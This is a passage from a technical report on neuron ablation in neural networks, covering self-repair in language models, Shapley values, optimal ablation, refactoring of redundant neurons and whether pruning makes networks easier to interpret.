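| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Product, which needs every neuron | 0.5 | 0.33 |
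| Sum capped at 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Geneformer features | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Components that cover for each other push the ratio above 1, because removing them together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as redundancy, but one would expect a ratio below 1 from successive steps in a chain. If a feature in layer 5 depends on one in layer 0, removing the earlier feature already takes away much of what the later one would have passed on. The features came from different layers, so such chains are possible.

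In Geneformer, adding up the effects of single ablations overstates what the features contribute together, the opposite of the error with the "an" neurons. The separate effects of three features total about 70 percent more than their joint effect.

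## Do later layers make up for a neuron that has been switched off?

Later layers often make up for part of what an ablation removes, though most of the evidence comes from ablating attention heads or whole layers, not single neurons. Researchers call this self-repair, and it differs from redundancy within a layer. Switching off a neuron doesn't change the activations of other neurons in its layer, because they don't receive its output, but it does change the inputs to later layers and therefore their outputs.

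### Direct and total effects

Attention heads, the units that work in parallel in an attention block, add their outputs to a token's vector just as MLP neurons do. After the last layer, the model rescales this vector and converts it into logits, one number for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. If the rescaling stays fixed, each logit is a sum with one term for each component, such as an attention head or neuron.

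A neuron's direct effect on a logit is how far the logit falls when the experimenter ablates the neuron but holds every later component at its normal output. Its total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, is how far the logit falls when the later components' outputs can change in response. Self-repair is the direct effect minus the total effect.

Suppose neuron A adds 3 to the logit of the right word, and everything else, apart from a later neuron B, adds 5. B can hide most of A's contribution in two simple ways. It can cancel part of what A adds, or it can be a backup that starts working only when A is switched off.

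| | B erases | B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 |
| A off, B held at its normal output | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
| A off, B free to respond | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 |

In both networks, A has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1, so self-repair is 2. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pair of toy models in which the compensation is complete, so the total effect is zero. Much of the disagreement about self-repair is over which of these two patterns language models follow.

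### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the first case in 2023 by ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task in which the model has to end a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Several "name mover" heads copy that name to the output. When Wang's group replaced these heads' outputs with averages, heads in later layers, which the group called backup name movers, began to copy the name instead. Other heads, which normally lower the right name's logit, lowered it less. Both patterns in the table therefore seemed to occur at once.

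Wang's group suspected that dropout caused the backups, since training a network with random parts switched off should reward them. McGrath and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention and MLP layers one at a time, replacing each layer's output with values from other prompts. They did this on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

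"The Hydra Effect" reports that when one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still add to it in models that use it.

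The compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect that was removed. At layer 23 of 32, the attention layer's direct effect accounted for 92 percent of the variation in compensation across prompts, and nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers. But removing a whole layer is a much larger change than removing one neuron, so these results are weak evidence of how strongly a model compensates for a single neuron.

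### Single heads, normalisation and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text rather than on a single task. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and averaged the results over a million tokens. For many heads in later layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, and the same was true in other models.

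The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, from negligible to larger than the head's direct effect. When it was larger, removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair involves no component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no components after it,

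change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Rescaling alone restores 0.19 of the missing 0.5, even though no later layer changed its output to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda checked how often the vector shrank when they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens on which that head had its largest direct effect. The vector shrank on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. This estimate is rough because they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100 percent to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

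They also found erasure neurons, which behave like B in the erasing network. In Llama-7B, they ablated a head in layer 30 and examined the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP layer. In more than 40 percent of cases, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect.

Which neuron made the repair depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Many other neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

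They tentatively explain why later layers compensate with what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. If each layer improves the prediction built up by earlier layers, a later head can make the improvement that an ablated head would have made. In support, they report that GPT-2 small's backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text, even with nothing ablated. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have a replacement.

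### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair does have a single explanation. Its experiments intervene on individual neurons in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as the models classify statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts.

In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that had a large effect on the verdict. When they replaced the core's activations with those from the partner statement, the right answer's lead over the wrong one shrank by 53 to 57 percent.

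They then put every possible replacement value on one scale. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement. Replacing a with the value v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the partner's activation, and 0 is the midpoint between them, which favours neither answer.

Ordinary ablation gives different doses on different inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2, well past the partner's value. If the activations on another pair are 4.5 and 3.5, zero ablation gives a dose of −8. Mean ablation gave doses that averaged near 0 but reached 5.1 in size on some pairs. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw could therefore come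 from uneven doses, though nobody has reanalysed their data this way.

For each later component, the researchers measured E(λ), its contribution to the right answer's lead at a given dose. They did this by swapping the component's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both runs, and recording how far the lead fell. They found that the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

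E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the component's contribution when the core favours neither answer, and γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay.

One counterweight is neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model, which promotes the word "false". Its fitted values are own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398, so

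E(1) = −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791

E(0) = −0.393

E(−1) = −0.393 + 0.398 = 0.005

In the intact model, this neuron contributes negatively to the right answer. Removing the core's signal halves that negative contribution, and reversing the signal eliminates it. The measured averages were close to the line, at −0.76 for a dose of 1 (intact) and 0.04 for a dose of −1 (reversed). This rise of 0.8 is mostly the loss of the neuron's negative contribution, but someone who compared only those two doses might conclude that the neuron had taken over the core's job.

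The researchers tested 81 components downstream of the core, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The 68 included 49 MLP neurons, and nearly all the rest were parts of attention heads.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines predicted between 65 percent (Mistral) and 91 percent (Llama) of the variation (R²). This is a fairly easy test, because the new doses lie between the old ones. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, so the true responses are slightly curved. But the results are evidence against an abrupt switch, in which a component's response stays flat until most of the signal has gone and then jumps.

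Components whose incoming weights aligned more closely with the core's outgoing weights tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The weights are fixed before any ablation, so this suggests the coupling exists in the intact model. But the relationship isn't specific to the slope, because alignment predicted a component's normal contribution about equally well.

The researchers repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. The intervention could reach ten heads in the published circuit, and seven of them followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five that Wang's group had labelled as backups. The steepest slope by far belonged to a copy-suppression head, which attends to the name the model is about to predict and lowers its logit. Of the other three heads, two hardly responded and one had a curved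 response, which became nearly straight when the researchers added the copy-suppression head to the core.

### One standing coupling or several mechanisms?

Both accounts fit erasure neurons, which oppose a signal in the intact model and oppose it less when the signal weakens. Backups are harder to settle, because a negative slope does not mean that a component opposes the right answer in the intact model. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of the Mistral model also counts as a counterweight, with own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093:

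| Dose | Layer 31 neuron | Layer 24 neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.791 | 0.002 |
| 0 | −0.393 | 0.095 |
| −1 | 0.005 | 0.188 |

The layer 24 neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model and helps once the core's signal is gone, as a backup would. On the dose account, the neuron has another source of support that the core's signal normally cancels. If that is right, the law covers both of the patterns that the toy networks were meant to separate. The law therefore describes how components respond but doesn't show that they all play the same role.

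Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the parts of self-repair separately on the name task, zero-ablating whole attention heads. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair:

- 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads, which lowered the right name's logit less than before.
- 0.51 was the net response of all the other heads and MLP layers.
- The remaining 0.14 or so came from normalisation.

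Known suppressors therefore account for only a third of the repair. The 0.51 could include other counterweights, such as erasure neurons, so the result does not refute the dose account. In another test, Gupta and colleagues removed the ablated heads' output only from the inputs of selected backup heads. The backup heads hardly changed, which suggests they respond mainly to changes in other components rather than directly to the missing output.

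Normalisation is a separate mechanism in any case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5 percent of the response to it in the three neurons checked, but those experiments swapped activations instead of deleting them, and a swap need not shorten the final vector. The claim that self-repair has one explanation is therefore too strong for ordinary ablation. A narrower claim, that most components which seem to compensate were already coupled to the missing signal, is plausible but has had few tests:

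- Apart from the GPT-2 experiment, the evidence comes from true-or-false verdicts, read at a single token.
- The researchers chose components whose outgoing weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Components with less legible outputs might behave differently, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for them.
- The lines hold only for doses between −1 and 1, the range of natural activations. At a dose of −7, the line for the layer 31 neuron predicts a contribution of 2.39, but the measured average was 1.59. Zero ablation can easily fall outside this range.

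A better test would select components that seem to compensate on ordinary text, whatever words they promote, and then weaken the ablated neuron's signal in small steps from its normal value. A component that is always coupled to the neuron should respond from the first step, while a true backup should not respond until the signal is weak enough. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* accepts that finding such a backup would refute its account in that setting. The half-unit steps used so far are too coarse to rule out a short range near the normal value where a component does not respond.

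### Prunable neurons that still do work

In the erasing network, neuron A supplies 3 of the right word's logit, but switching A off lowers that logit only from 6 to 5. If no other word's logit is close to 5, the answer stays the same and A can be pruned, even though it contributes to the logit in the intact network.

The kind of compensation matters when an engineer deletes many neurons at once. In the erasing network, deleting both A and B leaves the logit at 5, no lower than after deleting A alone. In the backup network, deleting A lowers the logit from 8 to 7, and deleting B as well lowers it to 5.

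Because self-repair is usually partial, it rarely makes a very important component look idle. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large percentage cut in their measured effects seldom changes which ones stand out. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified. None of these studies counted how many neurons look prunable only because later layers compensate.

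How much later layers make up for a removed attention head seems to depend on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models on the name task after removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, so it did slightly better without those heads, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. One reason is that copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so less suppression can be lifted when the other heads are removed. A head that looks prunable in a small model may therefore be much harder to remove from a large one.

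## What measures a neuron's contribution better than removing it alone?

Four methods each correct some of the errors of single-neuron ablation, but none corrects them all. Removing neurons in groups reveals contributions that several neurons share, and Shapley values divide those contributions among them. A better replacement value for a removed neuron's output reduces the damage the replacement itself causes. Merging duplicate neurons before measuring them removes the arbitrary split between their outgoing weights.

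### Testing groups of neurons

Ablating the right group of neurons together measures their contribution correctly in both two-neuron networks, the capped network min(1, a₁ + a₂) and the pair of copies with outgoing weights of 5 and −4. But the right group is hard to find. Testing every subset took 64 runs for the six "an" neurons and would take about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 neurons.

Shilov and colleagues used an estimate that takes little compute to propose groups of neurons, and used ablation only to test them. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored every MLP neuron at the last token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict,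 and used a community-detection algorithm to find densely linked groups. They repeated this at six levels of coarseness and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

They tested each group on new prompts. Let P be the model's normal distribution over the next token, S a set of layers that contain members of the group, and D the KL divergence. The three tests are:

necessity = D(P ‖ P without the group's neurons in S)

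sufficiency = D(P ‖ P with only the group's neurons in S)

layer necessity = D(P ‖ P without any of the neurons in S)

Removing a neuron here means setting it to zero. The last two tests always keep the few "always on" neurons. A group counts as explaining a prompt if necessity and layer necessity are both at least 0.7 and sufficiency is at most 0.2. If the model were certain of its next token, a KL divergence of 0.7 would mean the token's probability had fallen to about 50 percent, and 0.2 to about 82 percent.

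One test isn't enough, as the capped network shows. Neuron 1 alone passes the sufficiency test, because keeping only that neuron leaves the output at 1, but it fails the necessity test, because removing it changes nothing. The two neurons together pass all three tests. In the pair with weights 5 and −4, the first neuron alone fails the sufficiency test, because keeping only that neuron gives an output of 5 instead of 1. The layer necessity test rules out layers that add nothing on a prompt, since any group of neurons in such a layer would look sufficient. But a group of the two capped neurons and several idle ones would also pass all three tests, so passing doesn't show that every member contributes.

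These groups explained at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7 percent, and at least twelve on 3.3 percent. Groups of 16 neurons or fewer were enough to explain a layer on about 6.7 percent of prompts.

Some of these successes are due to chance, since each prompt gives many groups and sets of layers an opportunity to pass. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. In a smaller run of a million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3 percent of prompts and the real ones 9.9 percent. Nearly a third of the real groups' coverage could therefore be matched without the right neurons being together, perhaps because one strong neuron is sometimes enough for a group to pass.

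Coverage also measures only how well a group accounts for what certain layers add to a prediction, because the tests leave every attention head and all the MLP neurons in other layers intact.

The search can also miss groups. For example, it would overlook both neurons in the capped network, as would the gradient-based circuit searches. Saturation in the final probability matters less, because when a model is choosing between two words, a high probability shrinks every neuron's gradient by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Gradients still work better than activation size alone. Groups proposed from activation size covered less than 3 percent of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups did.

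### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group earns among its members. For a network, imagine that all the neurons start switched off and join one at a time. Each neuron gets credit for the change in the output when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

φᵢ = average of [v(earlier neurons and i) − v(earlier neurons)]

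Here v is the output, or any other score, with only the listed neurons switched on.

In the capped network, whichever neuron joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each neuron joins first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The two values add up to the pair's full effect of 1, whereas the effects of removing each neuron alone add up to 0.

Averaging over orders doesn't help with the other pair. (This argument is original, not a published result.) When both activations are 1, the neuron with weight 5 adds 5 whether it joins first or second, and the other always adds −4. Their Shapley values are therefore 5 and −4, just as arbitrary as the results of removing them one at a time. Weights of 50 and −49 would give Shapley values of 50 and −49, although the network would compute the same function. Shapley's rule that interchangeable members get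 equal credit doesn't apply, because the next layer gives the two neurons different weights. Averaging doesn't help whenever the output is a plain sum, because each neuron then adds the same amount in any order.

A Shapley value also doesn't show whether neurons replace each other or depend on each other. To measure this, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, take the Shapley value of a pair treated as one unit, then subtract each neuron's value when the other is off. A negative result means the two overlap, and a positive one means they achieve more together than separately.

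| Output, with both activations at 1 | Change when each is removed alone | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| a₁ × a₂ | −1 and −1 | ½ and ½ | +1 |
| 5a₁ − 4a₂ | −5 and +4 | 5 and −4 | 0 |

The first two networks have the same Shapley values, even though one works with either neuron alone and the other needs both. Removing one neuron at a time distinguishes them. In the third network, the interaction is zero even if the two neurons are exact copies, so measuring the interaction would miss the redundancy too.

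### Shapley values in practice

The method came to neural networks partly from biology. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* applies Shapley's rule to experiments that disable several genes or neurons at once.

Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated Shapley values for the neurons in a 19-neuron network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 alone, which removed all eleven of its connections, hardly changed the score. But when the researchers silenced many combinations of neurons, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value. Cutting only its connection to itself also did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

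Neuron 0 controls the action "do nothing". One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that self-connection the player tends to freeze, but cutting the exciting input as well restores the score. This explains why the self-connection matters but not why neuron 0 ranks first, since silencing the neuron also prevents the freezing. Its high value must come from networks in which other neurons are already missing. Single ablation is the better measure for an engineer who only wants to know whether neuron 0 can be deleted from the intact network.

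Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the rule to much larger image classifiers, using mean ablation. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its final layer, so they estimated the values with three shortcuts:

- They sampled random orders instead of trying them all.
- They removed filters in each order only until the network stopped working, and counted all later contributions as zero.
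- They kept sampling only those filters that might or might not belong in the top 100.

The last two shortcuts each made the calculation about ten times faster. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. In tests on four image classes, removing the filters with the highest values for a class hurt recognition of that class more than removing the filters that had the largest effects when removed alone.

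These results show that the method finds important filters, but it may still give duplicates little credit in a large network. Suppose a network works normally until a fifth of its neurons are missing and then fails completely. If neurons are removed in a random order, an irreplaceable neuron gets credit whenever it is in the first fifth removed, so its value is about 0.2. A neuron with one duplicate gets credit only if both are in that fifth and it is removed second, which has a probability of ½ × 0.2², or 0.02. Each duplicate therefore gets a tenth of the credit of an irreplaceable neuron, although in the capped network it would get half.

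*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) found many neurons with low values in handwritten-digit classifiers that each had 200 hidden neurons. In the networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 160 neurons with the lowest values didn't affect accuracy. Because the researchers removed these neurons together, this is good evidence that they were jointly prunable, at least as measured by accuracy. The same procedure made networks trained without the penalty slightly less accurate.

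The same group also studied the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model. Sampling 1,000 orders took almost nine days on one GPU. At that speed, 1,000 orders of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take more than 40 years.

Dividing the credit among fewer parts takes less computation. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the query, key and value inputs of an attention head as three players, so an exact calculation needs only eight combinations. An engineer could also treat a group of neurons as one player, but the result would not show how much each neuron in the group contributes.

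The more basic objection, raised by Räuker and colleagues, is that Shapley values have limited use as causal explanations. For instance, they can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because they depend only on the network's outputs. Dixit and colleagues also point out that the values measure what a unit contributes but don't show how it does so.

Sampling can add further errors. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), a popular tool based on Shapley values wrongly marked 37 percent of a network's input features as relevant, even with a million samples. The error rate for neurons could be quite different.

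### Choosing a better replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two ways in which ablating a component can do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carries about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network respond as if it had received a different input, or can put its later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects how much the network relied on the component.

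Suppose a neuron's activation a is 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the rest, and the next layer computes |a − 2|. The output is always 1, whichever value the neuron takes. But mean ablation sets the activation to 2 and changes the output to 0, while zero ablation changes the output to 2. Replacing the activation with either 1 or 3 would leave the output unchanged.

Optimal ablation replaces a neuron's activation with the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest, on average, to its normal ones. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement, for example, does the average of the damage its possible values would do, which can't be less than the damage done by the best constant.

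The table's middle column uses the earlier example of a neuron with activations of 4, 1, 5 and 2 and an outgoing weight of 2. The last column compares the optimal score with each of the other scores for the median component in an experiment on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the name task.

| Replacement | Average squared change in the example | Optimal score as a share of this score in GPT-2 small |
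|---|---|---|
| Zero | 46 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 20 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 10 | 33.0% |
| Optimal constant | 10 | 100% |

When outputs are simply added together, the mean is the best constant replacement, and resampling doubles its squared error. The later layers of GPT-2 small do more than add outputs, and for the median component even mean ablation gave an importance score three times the one from the optimal constant. Most of a typical component's apparent importance on this task therefore came from the replacement value. This may not hold for single neurons, because replacing the output of a whole head or block is a much larger intervention.

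The replacement value can also change which circuits look good. Researchers had worked out a circuit for the name task by hand. With the other ablation methods tested, an automated search found smaller circuits whose KL divergence from the full model was 84 to 85 percent lower than the handmade circuit's. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29 percent better than the handmade one. The handmade circuit seems to have looked weak largely because of the values that replaced everything outside it.

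Finding the constants takes a separate round of training for each component or circuit, which is a practical drawback. The constants are also fitted to one task, so they can preserve a signal that is the same on every prompt. The 12 neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B would probably get low scores, because their activations were almost the same on every question about capitals.

Optimal ablation doesn't correct errors caused by redundancy. Each neuron in the capped network still scores zero. In the pair with weights 5 and −4, if the shared activation has variance σ², removing one neuron gives an average squared error of 25σ² or 16σ², while removing both gives only σ². The dose method, which varies the replacement value in steps, shows more about how later components respond, but it doesn't identify duplicates either.

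### Merging neurons before measuring them

Refactoring can remove the arbitrary split between the weights of duplicates. It merges the pair with weights 5 and −4 into one neuron with weight 1, and ablating that neuron changes the output by −1. Refactoring also helps with the capped network if the two neurons always have the same activation, a. Merging them gives min(1, 2a), and ablating the merged neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0.

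Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a general reason for doing this. A network is degenerate if many different settings of its weights compute the same function. They argue that degeneracy is a central obstacle to working out how a network computes, because its weights and activations reflect arbitrary choices as well as the computation. They identify three sources of it:

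- The activations in a layer are linearly dependent, as they are when neurons are redundant.
- The gradients passed back to a layer are linearly dependent, so some changes to the layer's weighted sums have little or no effect on the output.
- Several ReLU neurons are on for exactly the same inputs. Together they act like a linear layer, so changes to their incoming weights can offset changes to their outgoing ones.

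For each linear dependence among a layer's activations, every neuron in the next layer has one redundant incoming weight. For example, two identical neurons that feed a single output have two outgoing weights, but only their sum affects the output, so the pair has one effective parameter. Like Casper and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues count two networks as equivalent only if their outputs match, in this case on the training data.

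To remove the first kind of degeneracy, they use the refactoring already described, with the aim of making the network easier to analyse.

However, refactoring can replace one arbitrary choice with another, namely which neuron to remove. (This argument is also original.) In the earlier example where a₃ = a₁ + a₂, neuron 1 starts with an outgoing weight of 2. Removing neuron 3 changes that weight to 5, removing neuron 2 changes it to 1, and removing neuron 1 itself leaves it with no role, although every version computes the same function. Exact copies avoid this problem because the merged neuron has the same activation and total weight whichever copy remains.

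How often arbitrary splits cause trouble depends on training. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 41 for weights of 5 and −4 but only 0.5 for two weights of ½. It therefore pushes exact copies towards an even split, which gives each copy a reasonable score. The near-duplicates that Martinelli and colleagues found are harder to handle because their large opposite weights are useful to the network. Merging these neurons before measuring would remove part of the contribution the researcher wants to measure.

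The main drawback of refactoring is that it changes the neurons being studied. A researcher can partly check the result by ablating all the dependent neurons together in the original network. For exact copies, this has the same effect as ablating the merged neuron. The original and refactored networks may still behave differently on new data, where the dependence might not hold.

Some researchers study units other than the original neurons. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) represents each layer using new directions, leaving out those that don't affect the output. The method isolated the relevant features in small networks for modular addition and image classification, but in two language models the features were no easier to interpret. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks instead for directions in the weights that can be removed on some inputs but not others.

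Directions are worth considering as well as neurons because a single quantity can be spread over several neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) explains that replacing whole activations can't isolate such quantities when their sets of neurons overlap. Suppose two neurons have activations p + q and p − q. Ablating either neuron disturbs both p and q. To remove only p, a researcher has to replace the average of the two activations, which is p, and preserve their difference, which is 2q. Group tests don't solve this problem, because ablating both neurons removes both quantities.

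### Comparing the methods

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group tests | Does this group account for what its layers add? | A search for groups, then three ablations per group, set of layers and prompt | Groups that the search misses, and idle members |
| Shapley values | How much does this neuron add, averaged over all orders? | 2ⁿ combinations, or many sampled orders | Arbitrary weight splits, and whether neurons overlap or cooperate |
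| Optimal ablation | How well can the network do without this neuron's information about the input? | Training a constant for each neuron | Duplicates, and signals that are constant across the task |
| Refactoring first | What do dependent neurons contribute after merging? | Recording activations and refitting weights in each layer | Substitutes in other layers, and the choice of which neurons to keep |

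## Does removing frivolous neurons make a network easier to interpret?

Removing frivolous neurons leaves fewer neurons to examine, but there is little evidence that it makes the remaining ones easier to interpret. The most interpretable neurons so far come from language models that researchers trained with very few connections per neuron, and those models became easier to interpret as they gained neurons.

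### Fewer neurons and clearer neurons

Removing frivolous neurons could make a network easier to interpret because there would be less to explain and each remaining neuron might have a clearer role. Casper and colleagues had reason to expect clearer neurons in thin networks, since prunable neurons don't seem to represent anything essential to the task and a redundant neuron may mix several features.

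Removing frivolous neurons leaves fewer neurons to interpret, but it may save less work than the reduction suggests. A researcher who wants to explain one behaviour already works with a small circuit, such as the roughly 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Removal helps more if the aim is to describe every neuron in the network.

The second claim faces a simple objection (original to this report, not a published result). Suppose an engineer deletes or refactors away some of a layer's neurons and doesn't fine-tune the network. The layer's other neurons keep their incoming weights, so their activations stay the same on every input. They therefore don't become easier to interpret by any measure that depends only on which inputs activate them. Refactoring can make their outgoing weights easier to understand, as when it replaces weights of 5 and −4 with a single weight of 1.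 Neurons in later layers may change, but only as far as their inputs do.

Removing frivolous neurons can raise a layer's average interpretability without making any individual neuron easier to interpret. If 40 of a layer's 100 neurons respond to a recognisable concept and an engineer removes 30 of the other 60, the share that respond to a recognisable concept rises from 40 to 57 percent.

### Synthesized images from thin and wide networks

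Casper and colleagues tested whether neurons are easier to interpret in thin networks. They compared ResNet18s at a quarter and four times the standard width, and Inception-v3s at a quarter and the full standard width. In each of several layers, they picked eight neurons at random and used the program Lucid to synthesize an image that excites each neuron as strongly as possible.

They scored each image by its total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between adjacent pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3. They took a lower score to mean a more interpretable neuron.

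For each layer, they ranked the 16 images from lowest to highest variation and added up the ranks of the thin network's eight. They then shuffled the ranks 100,000 times. The p value is the share of shuffles that gave a total at least as low as the real one, so a value near 0 favours the thin network and a value near 1 favours the wide one. These are the results for ResNet18:

| Block | p value | Average variation, thin ÷ wide |
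|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.751 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.88 |

The results clearly favoured the thin network only in the last block. In Inception-v3, they favoured the thin network in four of the twelve layers tested (p below 0.025) and the wide one in two (p above 0.975), with no clear difference in the other six. The thin network did better in all of the last three layers, which hints at an effect near the output. But those three differences were no longer clear when the researchers scored the images' Fourier transforms, which describe an image as a mixture of waves. Casper and colleagues found more evidence for their hypothesis than against it, but no consistent trend across layers.

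With only eight neurons per network, the test can detect only large differences. For p to fall below 0.025, the thin network's image has to be smoother in at least 51 of the 64 possible pairings, or about 80 percent. The networks were also trained separately, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs. And because the neurons were a random sample, the results don't show whether the frivolous ones were harder to interpret than the rest.

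Total variation is also a poor measure of interpretability. A plain grey image gets the best possible score but reveals nothing about the neuron, while a clear picture of fur or a wire fence scores badly. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might produce a smooth image of only one. Synthesized images may not be the best material to judge, since Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which natural images could better help people predict a neuron's responses.

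### Neurons before and after compression

The survey by Räuker and colleagues cites seemingly conflicting evidence on whether compression makes networks more interpretable. It cites one study, in its discussion of frivolous neurons, as finding that the remaining neurons were more interpretable after compression, and another, in its discussion of sparsity, that found no improvement.

*Exploiting Kernel Sparsity and Entropy for Interpretable CNN Compression* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2018) doesn't support the claim that removing frivolous neurons makes a network easier to interpret, though it is cited for it. Its method scores each feature map entering a layer by how much information the map seems to carry. It then merges the small grids of weights applied to low-scoring maps and drops the lowest-scoring maps from the layer's input. This cut ResNet-50's arithmetic by a factor of 4.7, while the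 share of images with the right label among the network's top five guesses fell by only 0.35 percentage points.

Li and colleagues did not measure how interpretable the neurons were before and after compression. "Interpretable" in their title refers to how the method chooses what to compress. Their closest evidence about individual neurons is a set of feature maps for a photograph of a bird, in which higher-scoring maps show more of the bird.

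Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, did measure this, but they removed weights and kept every neuron. They repeatedly removed 20 percent of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They then used network dissection, which relies on images whose pixels people have labelled with colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each neuron, it marks the pixels where the neuron is most active and calculates

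overlap = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels either marked or labelled)

A neuron counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept is above 0.05, which is a low bar.

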